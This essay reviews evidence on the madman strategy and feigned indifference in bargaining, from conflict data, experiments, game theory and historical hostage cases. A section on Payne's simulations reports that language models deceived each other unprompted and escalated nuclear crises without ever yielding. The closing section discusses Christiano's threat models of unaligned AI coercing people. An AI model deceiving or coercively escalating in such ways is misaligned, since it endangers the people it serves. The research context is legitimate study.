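McManus measured how mad each leader seemed to other people, whatever his actual state of mind. Her assistants searched news reports for adjectives such as "crazy", "insane" and "irrational", counted a result only if the word described a country's leader, and passed ambiguous cases to her. The scores cover 1986 to 2010, and most leaders scored zero. She called a reputation strong if its score was in the top 15 per cent of those above zero, because scores rise steeply from about that point. She classed the other scores above zero as slight reputations.

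Saddam Hussein, Robert Mugabe, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and Kim Jong Il all have high totals, as one would expect. The highest score for a single year belongs to Abdalá Bucaram, the president of Ecuador, whom Congress removed in 1997 for mental incapacity. More surprisingly, the leaders with slight reputations for madness include Tony Blair and Australia's John Howard. A few insults in the press were enough to put a leader in this group, so its results are partly about ordinary politicians with harsh critics.

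### Leaders thought mad as targets

McManus first tested whether other countries are less likely to start military disputes with leaders who have a reputation for madness. Her main sample has 62,384 observations, each covering one year in which one leader could have started a dispute with another. Disputes include fighting, threats and displays of force, such as sending a ship into contested waters. They occurred in about 0.7 per cent of observations. She controlled for military strength, distance, democracy, years of peace between the two countries, and the number of disputes each leader had recently started. She also used each leader's reputation from the year before, so that it would not reflect insults provoked by the dispute itself.

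McManus's estimates imply that a reputation for madness makes a leader more likely to be targeted by other countries. A leader who would otherwise have a 0.7 per cent chance of becoming a target has about a 1.1 per cent chance with a slight reputation and about a 6 per cent chance with a strong one.

The result for strong reputations held when McManus left out quotations, a useful check because politicians have an obvious motive for calling their enemies mad. It also held when she used only sources from outside the United States and when she widened the sample to about 605,000 observations. Leaders whom the press described as resolute were not clearly more likely than others to become targets, which suggests that the result isn't just a by-product of being in the news.

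It is less certain that the reputation itself provoked the disputes. Saddam appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the estimates. He had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a count of his recent disputes only partly captures the reasons governments had for confronting him afterwards. When McManus restricted the comparison to a matched sample of similar cases, the estimate fell by about a quarter but remained clearly above zero. The data are therefore good evidence that seeming mad does not protect a leader from challenges, but weaker evidence that it invites them.

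### When a leader thought mad starts the dispute

The madman theory is mainly about leaders who make demands, so McManus also studied 759 disputes that had already begun. She recorded whether the target responded with a threat, a display of force or an attack of its own. Targets did so in about 42 per cent of disputes. Her estimates imply that, in an average dispute, the chance of such a response rises to about 59 per cent if the leader who started it has a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall.

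This finding is much more fragile than the one about targets. Only about 15 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation. When McManus used the scores themselves instead of the two categories and dropped the six disputes with the highest scores, the estimated effect shrank by more than half and she could no longer distinguish it from chance. The effect also disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years. When she kept only the disputes in which someone was trying to change the existing situation, the cases closest to the theory, the estimate changed direction, but it was too imprecise to count as evidence of a benefit.

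An earlier version of the research, *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite. It used news reports from 1986 to 2005 and counted the top 20 per cent of leaders as "really mad". Targets reciprocated against these leaders 43 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for leaders who seemed sane. Yet the "really mad" leaders were about two-thirds less likely to win their disputes. Many targets apparently didn't respond to a provocation but conceded nothing either.

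The lack of a military response is therefore a poor sign that a target has conceded, since a government may ignore a threat because it is afraid or because it doesn't take the threat seriously. The two versions also show how much the answer depends on which years and leaders the researcher includes.

McManus found that military strength mattered too. She had originally miscoded the variable for relative strength, and correcting it in 2020 barely changed most of her results but substantially changed those about strength. The table uses her corrected estimates to show the rough chance that a target will reciprocate in a dispute where that chance would otherwise be the average 42 per cent.

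| Share of the two countries' military capabilities held by the one that starts the dispute | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 39% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness clearly helped only when the leader's country held less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined capabilities. McManus concludes that seeming mad mainly benefits leaders of weak countries who seem only slightly mad.

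McManus attributes this to a lack of assurance, which matters less when the leader is too weak to do much damage after he gets what he wants. That doesn't fit the results for leaders as targets, where a reputation for madness harmed weak leaders more than strong ones. McManus suggests that mistrust may matter more once a dispute is under way. Another possibility is that governments prefer to confront the alarming leaders they expect to beat.

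### The crises that never happen

Records of disputes leave out demands that a frightened neighbour accepts before any military move. For example, two leaders might each make 100 demands. Neighbours quietly accept 60 from the leader they think is mad. The other 40 become disputes, and the targets resist in 24 of them. Neighbours accept only 20 demands from the calmer leader and resist 32 of the other 80. A researcher who sees only the disputes will find that targets resisted the madman 60 per cent of the time and the calm leader 40 per cent of the time. But the madman did better overall, because targets resisted only 24 of his 100 demands, compared with 32 of the calm leader's.

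The bias could also run the other way. A leader who seems mad may scare off everyone who was likely to give in, or he may choose fights that a more cautious leader would avoid. McManus tried to account for this by jointly estimating which disputes begin and how targets respond, allowing unmeasured causes of the first to affect the second. She found almost no link between those causes and targets' responses, and a strong reputation for madness still made reciprocation more likely. However, her margin of error allows for a moderate link in either direction. This kind of analysis also cannot count concessions that went unrecorded.

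### Pacts with leaders who seem mad

Treaties offer some evidence that nervous countries seek assurance from neighbours with a reputation for madness. In a nonaggression pact, countries promise not to use force against each other. Between 1986 and 2010, a pair of countries had about a 0.23 per cent chance of entering one in a given year if no reputation for madness was involved. The chance rose to 0.29 per cent with a slight reputation and 1.02 per cent with a strong one. These estimates use McManus's scores and control for factors including rivalry, relative strength and alliances. Strong reputations mattered most between countries that were close together and mattered less when the weaker country had more allies, as one would expect if fear drove the pacts.

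Leaders who seem mad also have reasons to sign pacts. A pact can ease their isolation and suggest that their madness is limited to certain issues, the kind McManus thinks is most useful. Saddam signed one with Saudi Arabia in 1989. The next year he invaded Kuwait, and the Saudis joined the coalition against him. Hitler signed pacts with Poland, Denmark and the Soviet Union, and later attacked all three.

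A pact gains a threatener little, because he makes the same promise as the other signatories. Fear also may not explain the pattern, since leaders with strong reputations for madness were more likely to enter defence and consultation treaties as well, which commit countries to helping or consulting each other. Some of these leaders may have wanted any partner they could find. A treaty with many members also counts once for every pair of countries that joins it, so a few large regional agreements could account for much of the result.

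### What survey respondents do

In a survey experiment, people read about an imaginary situation and say what they would do, and the researcher randomly varies some of the details. If one group reads about a leader who seems mad and another about a leader who seems sane, any difference between their answers beyond chance should come from that detail. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five of these experiments. The results supported the madman strategy more clearly than most earlier research had, but seeming mad gave leaders only limited advantages in coercing foreign opponents and did them significant harm at home.

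Schwartz and McManus could both be right, because they ask different questions. Schwartz's experiments estimate the effect of changing only a leader's apparent madness. In the real world, leaders usually become known as madmen by invading their neighbours, killing their relatives or breaking their promises, which gives opponents other reasons to resist. McManus can control for only part of this behaviour.

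A survey respondent can also concede by ticking a box and doesn't have to deal with the leader afterwards, whereas a government has to think about his next demand. A respondent who assumes that conceding will end the crisis may therefore give in to a threat that a warier government would resist.

In the abstract of her talk in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus acknowledges that seeming mad makes threats more credible, but adds that it weakens assurance, especially if the reputation is very strong. Survey experiments may mainly pick up the gain in credibility, while her data on real disputes reflect both effects. This would explain much of the disagreement, though nobody has tested it by varying the credibility of both the threat and the assurance in the same experiment.

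The domestic costs matter because a leader needs support at home to carry out a threat. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, argues that these costs were a key reason Nixon hid his own madman strategy from the American public. It says they also help explain why Trump's trade war is unpopular, since people tend to dislike losses more than they like gains, and voters notice higher prices long before any new factory opens. Nixon's decision in October 1969 to drop his planned attack, partly for fear of protests, fits this account. An opponent who expects voters to restrain a leader has less reason to believe his threats. Dictators have less to fear from voters, so Schwartz's second finding probably applies best to democracies.

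### Anger and mood swings in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied a milder form of the tactic by having people bargain with someone who seems angry. *Get Mad and Get More than Even* (Sinaceur and Tiedens, 2006) reports two experiments, one with face-to-face negotiations. People conceded more to an angry counterpart than to one who showed no anger, but mainly when they themselves had poor alternatives to a deal. They apparently took the anger as a sign of toughness.

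The importance of alternatives fits the calculation of critical risk. A buyer who can get the same car across the road loses little if the seller storms out, so w is high and the seller's anger gives the buyer little reason to pay more. Power has a similar effect. Van Kleef and Côté (2007) found that weaker negotiators tended to give way to anger, but powerful ones became more demanding if they thought it was inappropriate.

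Because constant anger is predictable, Sinaceur and three colleagues compared it with changing emotions in *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (2013). In one experiment, people negotiated face to face with someone who either stayed angry or switched between anger and happiness. In another, they received messages from a simulated opponent. In a third, they read about a negotiator who either stayed angry or alternated between anger and disappointment. In all three, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator, apparently because they felt less in control of the outcome.

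These experiments are the closest laboratory parallel to Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer, but they point to a different mechanism, because people conceded even though nothing terrible could happen. The discomfort of dealing with a moody person may be enough to win a better price for a car, but not nearly enough to make a state give up a province.

The madman strategy requires a performance, which can backfire. In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) compared surface acting, in which a person shows anger without feeling it, with deep acting, in which the person first works up real anger. Counterparts demanded more from surface actors than from negotiators who showed no emotion, because they trusted the surface actors less. They demanded less from deep actors, because deep actors seemed tough.

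A calm leader who fakes a tantrum may thus end up worse off than if he had stayed calm, while one who talks himself into a rage may gain from it. Real rage is dangerous, however, in a leader with nuclear weapons. Participants in these studies judged faces and voices directly, whereas foreign governments usually learn about a leader's temper from diplomats, intelligence reports and television. Governments may therefore be worse at spotting a fake, or more suspicious because they know what he stands to gain.

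Laboratory negotiations usually involve small stakes and strangers who will never meet again, so a participant who resents being bullied has no later chance to take revenge, form an alliance or buy weapons. This setup favours the person who acts angry, because it leaves out most of the ways McManus thinks a reputation for madness does harm.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can also have language models play both sides of a crisis that would be unsafe to stage with people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other had stronger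 conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear launch. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, with no numbers to show which were more extreme.

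Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, models reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Payne's models also tried to deceive each other without being told to. One model's reasoning listed two explanations for a mismatch between its opponent's signals and actions, "deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and then assumed deception. An opponent who reasons this way treats erratic behaviour as calculated, so feigned madness would not convince it. American officials had come to view Khrushchev similarly by 1959. A single passage can't show how often the models reasoned this way, or whether it affected who won.

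The game also produced some recklessness that no model had chosen, because the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. Only that model was told that the change was an accident, so its opponent could mistake it for a sudden loss of control. Payne also gave one of the leaders a taste for risk, so a model playing that leader may have acted boldly only because its role called for it.

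Even a model's real habits were a poor guide to what it would do next. Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. An opponent who had learned what to expect from GPT-5.2 in games without a deadline would have been badly misled in games with one.

Other experiments have tested how models respond to an opponent's manner. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) had language models bargain with each other and found that pretending to be desperate could raise a model's payoff by 20 per cent against GPT-4. The result suggests that a performance could influence GPT-4, but it is not evidence of fear, because acting desperate is nearly the opposite of acting fierce. According to Payne, when Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security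 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were more aggressive and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Models that treat all opponents alike provide little evidence about the value of seeming mad.

Payne also cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them. The added credibility comes from reducing human control over the decision, so automation works as a commitment rather than a form of madness.

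Simulations can show how particular models behave under particular rules, which is useful to anyone thinking of consulting a model in a crisis. They can't show how frightened people would react, because a model has no country or family to lose. Language models were also trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War, very likely including Schelling and Kahn, so they may act as strategists predict partly because those predictions were in their training data. The rules of Payne's games also limit what can be concluded from them, since every game ended with a winner, while real crises often end in a compromise that both sides can call a success. And because no model ever gave in, the games can't show what sort of behaviour makes an opponent concede.

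The table sets the main pieces of evidence side by side.

| Evidence | Population | What was projected | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McManus, leaders as targets | 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders | Madness, as described in the press | Strong reputations went with many more challenges | A few notorious leaders have great influence |
| McManus, leaders who start disputes | 759 disputes | Madness, as described in the press | Strong reputations met more resistance; slight ones helped weak countries | Very few cases; quiet concessions are missing |
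| Nonaggression pacts | Pairs of countries, 1986–2010 | Madness, as described in the press | Strong reputations went with more pacts | Other kinds of treaty increased too |
| Schwartz | Respondents in five survey experiments | A leader's apparent madness | Limited gains abroad, significant costs at home | Imaginary crises |
| Sinaceur and Tiedens | Participants in two experiments | Anger | Larger concessions from people with poor alternatives | Low stakes |
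| Sinaceur and colleagues | Participants in three experiments | Changing emotions | Larger concessions than steady anger won | No real danger |
| Côté and colleagues | Laboratory participants | Faked anger | Higher demands from the other side | No lasting relationship |
| Payne | Three language models, 21 games | Threats and deceptive signals | More escalation than compliance | No model ever gave in |

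## Feigned indifference and the power of caring less

Most of this evidence concerns people who try to look dangerous. The target of a threat can instead feign indifference to the threatened loss, hoping the other side will ask for less or drop the threat.

Suppose a thief steals a woman's violin and threatens to burn it unless she pays him £500. The violin is worth £2,000 to her, so her critical risk is 0.25. She tells him she hardly ever played it and he can do what he likes. Other owners might say much the same for different reasons.

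| Attitude | What is true of the owner | What might make her pay |
|---|---|---|
| Feigned indifference | She loves the violin and hides it | A believable threat to burn it |
| Real indifference | She was about to give the violin away | A trivial demand |
| A good alternative | She loves the violin, but her insurer would pay her £1,600 | Finding out that the policy has lapsed |
| Refusal on principle | She loves the violin but won't pay thieves | A threat to something she values more than the principle |
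| Recklessness | She loves the violin but is too angry to think about losing it | Time to calm down |

The insured owner would lose only £400 if the violin burned, which is less than the demand, so she refuses even if she is certain the thief means it. The principled owner would lose the full £2,000, but she also hates giving in to a thief. If that feels as bad to her as losing another £1,600, conceding is as bad as losing £2,100, and she refuses too. The feigner is the only one of the five who has thought about the threat and would pay if she came to believe it.

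A person who cares could also pretend to have insurance or a principle. A principle is probably easier to fake than indifference, because someone who refuses on principle can still weep over the violin, which would expose someone who claimed not to care about it.

### Walking away and giving up a hostage

People feign indifference to two kinds of loss. One is the failure of the talks, as when a house buyer shrugs and says there are plenty of other houses. The other is harm to someone or something they already have, as when a father tells kidnappers to keep his son.

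The buyer's pretence is much safer than the father's. If the seller calls her bluff, she loses only the chance to buy the house, and she can often return the next morning with a better offer. She also has control over how her indifference is tested, because either side can end the negotiation by refusing to agree. The father has no such control, because only the kidnappers decide whether, when and how badly to hurt the boy, and he can't undo the harm with a later offer.

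### What a believed alternative is worth

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for predicting how two people will divide something. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes it as choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement outcomes. Suppose A and B are splitting 100 and have disagreement outcomes of a and b. If A's share is x, the rule maximises:

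(x − a)(100 − x − b)

The product is largest when both sides gain equally, which gives A a share of (100 + a − b)/2. If both disagreement outcomes are 0, each side gets 50. If B instead believes that A's is 40, A gets 70, which is the 40 plus half of the remaining 60. Two other well-known rules that Kıbrıs describes, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, also give A 70 here.

If A has no such alternative, the lie is worth 20. A bigger lie would earn more, but only up to a point. Suppose B can really get 30 elsewhere. An honest A would get 35, and an A who claimed an alternative worth 60 would get 65. If A claims 80, the two sides together need at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so there is no deal and A gets nothing.

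A usually has to choose the lie without knowing B's alternative. If that alternative is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30, claiming 60 earns A 72.5 on average. Claiming 90 earns 95 half the time and nothing the other half, or 47.5 on average. The risk of no deal is greater if both sides lie. If two people with no alternatives each claim to have one worth 60, they will fail to agree and lose the whole 100.

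Nash's rule may exaggerate what an alternative is worth. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued in 1989 that an alternative should affect the deal only if it is better than what the bargainer would get without it. If A can leave and take 40 but expects 50 from staying, B has no reason to fear that A will leave. In their experiment, pairs divided £7 while one member could leave with a fixed sum. Nash's rule, with the fixed sum as the disagreement outcome, predicts that someone who could leave with £2 will get £4.50. Their argument predicts about half of the £7, and it fitted the results better.

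If they are right, a small lie about an alternative is useless. Claiming an alternative worth 40 out of 100 gains A nothing extra, while claiming one worth 65 gets A 65. Nash's rule remains a reasonable guide when talks might collapse against both sides' wishes, because each side then has to worry about what it would be left with.

The same formula shows what feigned indifference to a hostage could be worth. Suppose A and B are again dividing 100, but B will destroy something that A values at 60 if they don't agree. A's disagreement outcome is then −60, and A gets only 20. If A persuades B that the thing is worthless to A, A gets 50, which is 30 more than without the pretence. But if B isn't persuaded and the talks fail, A loses 60 as well as the deal. This assumes that both sides expect B to carry out the threat and that B would lose nothing by doing so.

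Bargaining outcomes may depend heavily on each side's beliefs about the other's losses. *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* (Crawford, 1980) examines a theory that grew out of Zeuthen's measure of willingness to risk conflict and predicts the same division as Nash's rule. The theory assumes that both bargainers see the costs of disagreement the same way. Crawford found that even a small departure from this assumption could change the predictions drastically, depending on how optimistic the bargainers were about those costs. A bargainer who feigns indifference is trying to make the two sides see those costs differently.

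### Lies about risk and taste

A bargainer can also hide how much he fears a breakdown. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied people who misstate their attitude to risk. Kıbrıs illustrates the problem with a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff, t, that the country will charge on EU goods while it prepares to join. The tariff can be anything from 0 to 1, and the country wants it high.

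If neither side minds risk, their payoffs are t for the country and 1 − t for the EU, and Nash's rule sets the tariff at 0.5. If the country dislikes risk, its payoff might be √t. It still prefers a higher tariff, but it is less willing to gamble on getting one. The rule now maximises (1 − t)√t, and the tariff falls to a third. The country therefore gains by hiding its fear of risk, and the EU would likewise gain by hiding its own.

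| | EU claims not to mind risk | EU admits that it dislikes risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Country claims not to mind risk** | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **Country admits that it dislikes risk** | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Whatever the other side does, the country gets a higher tariff by claiming not to mind risk, and the EU gets a lower one by doing the same. Crawford and Varian showed that, under Nash's rule, each side always does best to claim as little fear of risk as it can. When they are dividing a single good, both do this and each gets half.

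When bargainers deny that they dislike risk, their lies cancel out, whereas lies about their alternatives can destroy a deal. This is partly because, in the model, bargainers can deny disliking risk but can't claim to enjoy it, which limits how far they can lie. The advantage of seeming unafraid can also disappear when the agreement is itself a gamble that might leave someone worse off than no deal, because a timid bargainer may then need better terms before signing.

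When there are several goods to divide, people can also pretend not to want the things they want most. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) analysed two people who each report their preferences, truthfully or not, before a rule such as Nash's divides the goods. He found that lying need not spoil the result. The game has an equilibrium that gives both people what they would choose, given their true preferences, if they had equal budgets and faced prices at which everything sells.

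Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to trade in goods that people already own and to public projects. The result holds because, in these equilibria, the two people report preferences that match the market prices. When one person reports this way, the other cannot get more by lying than his budget would buy at those prices. But Kıbrıs warns that other outcomes can be wasteful, with a division that both sides would gladly change.

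These models show what a lie would earn if the rule treated it as true. They leave out a real opponent's ability to investigate or test the claim. They also contain no threats, so they are a much better guide to a buyer who hides her enthusiasm than to a father who disowns his son.

### The principle of least interest

In 1938 the American sociologist Willard Waller made a similar argument about love affairs. He wrote that the partner with the least interest in continuing a relationship can "dictate the conditions of association", and he called this the principle of least interest. He was influenced by another sociologist, Edward Ross, who thought that people who care less can exploit those who care more in many kinds of relationship.

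Sprecher, Schmeeckle and Felmlee (2006), in *The Principle of Least Interest*, followed dating couples for several years and repeatedly asked both partners which of them was more emotionally involved. The less involved partners felt they had more control over whether the relationship continued. Couples with equal involvement were more satisfied and more likely to stay together.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Weak and Strong Links* describes a study of 315 unmarried American couples aged 18 to 34. In 35 per cent of them, one partner was much more committed than the other, roughly the gap between the 69th and 31st percentiles of commitment. Both partners in these couples reported more conflict and aggression than those in evenly committed couples. Relationships were most likely to end when the woman was the less committed partner. Those in which the man was less committed lasted about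 as well as evenly committed ones.

The less committed partner may thus have more power over a relationship that is worth less to both of them. The cause could also run the other way, because people lose interest in bad relationships. These studies are about people who really were less involved. A person who only pretends to be may win some concessions, but might also drive away someone he wants to keep.

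### John Marshal's anvils and hammers

A famous refusal to care about a hostage comes from the civil war between King Stephen of England and the Empress Matilda. Around 1152, Stephen besieged a castle at Newbury belonging to John Marshal, a supporter of Matilda. According to Berkshire History's *The Siege of 'Newbury Castle'*, the defenders beat off an assault and then asked for a truce. Stephen granted one day, then agreed to give John more time to consult Matilda on condition that John hand over a son as a hostage.

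John gave Stephen his son William, who was five or six, as a hostage, and then used the truce to restock the castle. Stephen threatened to hang the boy. In the translation on Twenty Trees' *Early Medieval Books, The History of William Marshal*, John replied that he did not care about the child, because he still had "the anvils and the hammers" to forge better ones.

The source for this is a 19,214-line poem about William's life. According to De Re Militari, a website on medieval warfare, William's family commissioned the poem, and its author wrote it a few years after his death. William died in 1219, so the author was writing about 70 years after the siege, for people who wanted a stirring story. The historical novelist Chadwick, in *Anvils and Hammers*, argues against taking the speech at face value. John may have said something like it, but nobody can be confident about what he said, let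 alone what he felt.

In the poem, Stephen's men took William to the gallows, but Stephen could not bring himself to hang him. The two were soon playing a game of knights, using plants as the pieces. William later became one of the most admired knights in Europe and regent of England. His father's reply did not save the castle, which Stephen eventually captured.

Stephen may not have believed John. He took William to the gallows, which suggests that he wanted to see whether John would give in. If Stephen had been sure that John was indifferent, the threat would have gained him nothing, though he might still have hanged the boy to punish John or to warn other fathers against breaking their word. Get History's *William Marshal* quotes the historian Thomas Asbridge as saying that using children as hostages was common but sacrificing one for military advantage was not. John's answer would therefore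 have surprised Stephen, who had accepted William as a hostage because he assumed that a father would care.

Get History also mentions that people thought Stephen soft, which suggests a simpler explanation for John's refusal. He may have loved his son and guessed that the king would never hang a small boy. In that case, he doubted the threat, and his talk of anvils and hammers was bravado. The outcome fits this explanation at least as well as it fits successful feigned indifference.

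### Caterina Sforza at Forlì

In April 1488 conspirators from the Orsi family murdered Girolamo Riario, the lord of Forlì in northern Italy, and captured his wife, Caterina Sforza, and their children. The commander of the town's fortress refused to surrender. Caterina offered to go in and persuade him, leaving her children behind as security. Once inside, she refused to come out and threatened the conspirators with revenge.

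Machiavelli told the story about 30 years later, in a chapter on conspiracies in his *Discourses*. In his version, the conspirators threatened to kill the children, and Caterina stood on the wall, lifted her skirts and shouted that she had the means to make more. His later *Florentine Histories* keeps the reply but leaves out the gesture. Leone Cobelli and Andrea Bernardi, two chroniclers who lived in Forlì, don't mention the gesture either. Machiavelli used the story in the *Discourses* to warn plotters against leaving anyone alive to take revenge, so he had a reason to make her fearsome.

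The conspirators did not kill the children. Within about two weeks, soldiers were on their way from Milan, which Caterina's family ruled, and the Orsi fled. She recovered the children unharmed without giving anything in return, and governed Forlì on behalf of her eldest son.

Whatever Caterina said on the wall, the conspirators had let her into the fortress because they were sure she loved her children. They may have changed their minds afterwards, but they had a stronger reason to spare the children, since killing the grandchildren of a duke of Milan while a Milanese army approached would have been close to suicide. As at Newbury, the threat probably failed because carrying it out would have done the captors no good, even if Caterina had wept.

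### J. Paul Getty's fourteen grandchildren

On 10 July 1973, kidnappers in Rome seized John Paul Getty III, the 16-year-old grandson of the American oil magnate J. Paul Getty, one of the richest men in the world. They demanded about $17 million. The elder Getty refused to pay. He said he had 14 other grandchildren, and if he paid a penny he would have 14 kidnapped grandchildren.

Getty's answer described a policy of not paying ransoms, though he was known to be stingy and people often remember it as proof that he did not care. If paying had made each of his other 14 grandchildren even five percentage points more likely to be kidnapped, he could have expected 0.7 more kidnappings. A loving grandfather could have made the same calculation. Some members of the family and the police also suspected at first that the boy had staged his own disappearance, so part of the delay came from doubting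 the threat.

The kidnappers did not accept that the family would never pay. They cut off the boy's right ear and posted it to a newspaper in Rome, but a postal strike delayed its arrival until November. They threatened to send more of him. By then they were asking for about $3 million, and Getty agreed to contribute. By most accounts he gave $2.2 million, the most he could deduct from his taxes, and lent his son the rest at 4 per cent interest. The kidnappers released the boy in December, after holding him for five months.

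The price had fallen by more than 80 per cent, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the refusal to pay. Kidnappers often start with a demand that they don't expect anyone to meet, so nobody knows what they would have accepted in July. The delay also led the kidnappers to cut off the boy's ear, which made further threats much more believable and tested whether the family's refusal was real. Once Getty paid, anyone who had thought him indifferent could see that he was willing to pay for the boy's release.

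His case is the best documented and the only one in which the captors hurt the hostage and the family paid. The two older stories are probably too favorable. If Stephen had hanged William, nobody would have commissioned a poem about him, and parents who lost their children by bluffing had little reason to repeat what they had said. The stories people remember are therefore a poor guide to how often this kind of refusal works.

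### What laboratories can test

Researchers can't ethically threaten something a participant loves, so there is little direct evidence about feigned indifference to harm. Experiments can test milder forms, in which people hide how much they want something.

The closest parallel is a 1997 experiment by the psychologists O'Connor and Carnevale, in which the negotiations included one issue on which both sides secretly wanted the same thing. A negotiator could pretend to want something else, then give way and ask for a concession in return. For example, an employee who would love to move to Leeds might feign reluctance and agree to go only for a higher salary. About 28 per cent of the participants misrepresented their preference on this issue, and the tactic tended to work.

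The experiment shows that some people will hide a preference without any training and can benefit from it. But the other side couldn't check, and participants lost only a few points if the bluff failed. The rest of the evidence is mixed. Negotiators who faked anger were trusted less, but feigned desperation helped language models, so appearing to care a great deal may help in some settings.

### Acting and keeping still

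A madman has to convince others that he would carry out his threat. He can prepare them by shouting, dismissing a cautious adviser or moving his bombers, and he controls when to start and stop. Nixon, for example, chose to end his alert after less than three weeks. If a madman is bluffing and fails to convince others, he can still decide not to carry out his threat.

A person who feigns indifference has to convince others that he would do nothing, and he has to keep doing nothing as the harm gets closer. In a kidnapping, he can't plead for the hostage, sell his house to raise money or attempt a rescue, because each would show the captor how much he values the hostage. The captor also decides how fast to escalate, and can start with a small injury to see how the family reacts.

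A father's inaction is weak evidence that he is indifferent, because he may be sure that the captor is bluffing or may have no money. Suppose a captor thinks that only 10 per cent of fathers are indifferent, and that a loving father has an even chance of hiding his feelings each time the captor does something worse. If the father shows no reaction the first time, the captor's estimate that he is indifferent rises to 18 per cent. After three times it is about 47 per cent, so the captor still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the father cares.

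The father can give in at any point, as long as the captor still wants a deal. But giving in late doesn't undo the harm already done, and it teaches the captor that hurting the hostage works. If the father never gives in and the captor finally believes him, the captor no longer has a reason to hurt the boy for money, but he also has no reason to keep the boy alive.

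## Whether people who care could pass as indifferent

Feigned indifference might suit a human-centered principal facing a growth maximizer better than it suits a kidnapped boy's father. The father has to hide his distress himself, while the principal could bargain through an AI system that shows none. Whether the principal could feign indifference convincingly is one test of the strategy-stealing assumption.

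### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI (AI with goals that people don't share) controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. He asks whether people could expect to shape at least 99 per cent of the long-run future. They could if, for every strategy the AI uses to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that works about as well. The influence people gain has to be flexible, because they don't yet know what they will want to do with it. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might start by making money, and people's AI systems could make money in the same way and pay it into a different account.

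The argument rests on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a total of 1. The games are also symmetric, so two players who swap actions swap shares. Suppose that one of 100 players is an AI and the other 99 are people. If each person independently chooses actions with the same probabilities as the AI, every player has the same expected share, 1/100, and the people together expect 99/100. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. It can do this by splitting into k − 1 groups, each as large as the group of remaining players, and having each group independently copy that group's strategy.

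The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can be sure of only half, and a commenter on Taylor's post showed that in some games it can't do better. The coalition also has to know how its opponent chooses. Taylor adds that real strategies are hard to copy because the best way to gain resources depends on things like location. But the most important limit for anyone facing a threat is that the shares always add up to 1, so nobody in these games can destroy anything or threaten to.

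### Strategies that people can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Three of them concern destruction, and one of those three is human fragility. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck ecosystems that people depend on. People can't make the same threat in return, because a plague wouldn't hurt the AI. They could attack its computers and power stations, and Christiano allows that machines' need for complicated infrastructure might be the greater weakness. He also mentions putting people into storage and reviving them later, which he thinks would work but would make most people very unhappy.

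Another is value-sensitive bargaining, in which the outcome depends on what the bargainers want as well as what they own. Christiano imagines that 99 per cent of agents share one set of values and 1 per cent another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the large group starts with 99, would keep 50 by giving in, and would be left with nothing if the threat were carried out, its critical risk is 49/99, so it should give in if the threat is about as likely as not to be genuine. If the small group asks for only a tenth, the large group keeps 90 and its critical risk falls to 0.09. The large group can't copy this strategy, because nobody would believe it would risk its own 99 to win part of the small group's 1.

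An actor that doesn't much mind whether the world survives can gain without threatening anyone, by using a profitable but dangerous technology that careful people would leave alone. Christiano doubts that this recklessness matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems far easier than causing it by accident. He has no firm view on how serious the bargaining problem is.

Feigned indifference could help with fragility, but it is of little use against threats to destroy the world or against reckless rivals. A growth maximizer would mind a plague only because of the lost labour, so people who passed for growth maximizers would be hard to threaten with one. But even a growth maximizer would mind the end of the world, which would destroy everything it owned, so an actor with 99 per cent of the world's resources can't escape that threat by pretending to care only about growth. A reckless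 rival gets its advantage from the risks it takes, and its competitors can't gain the same advantage just by seeming reckless.

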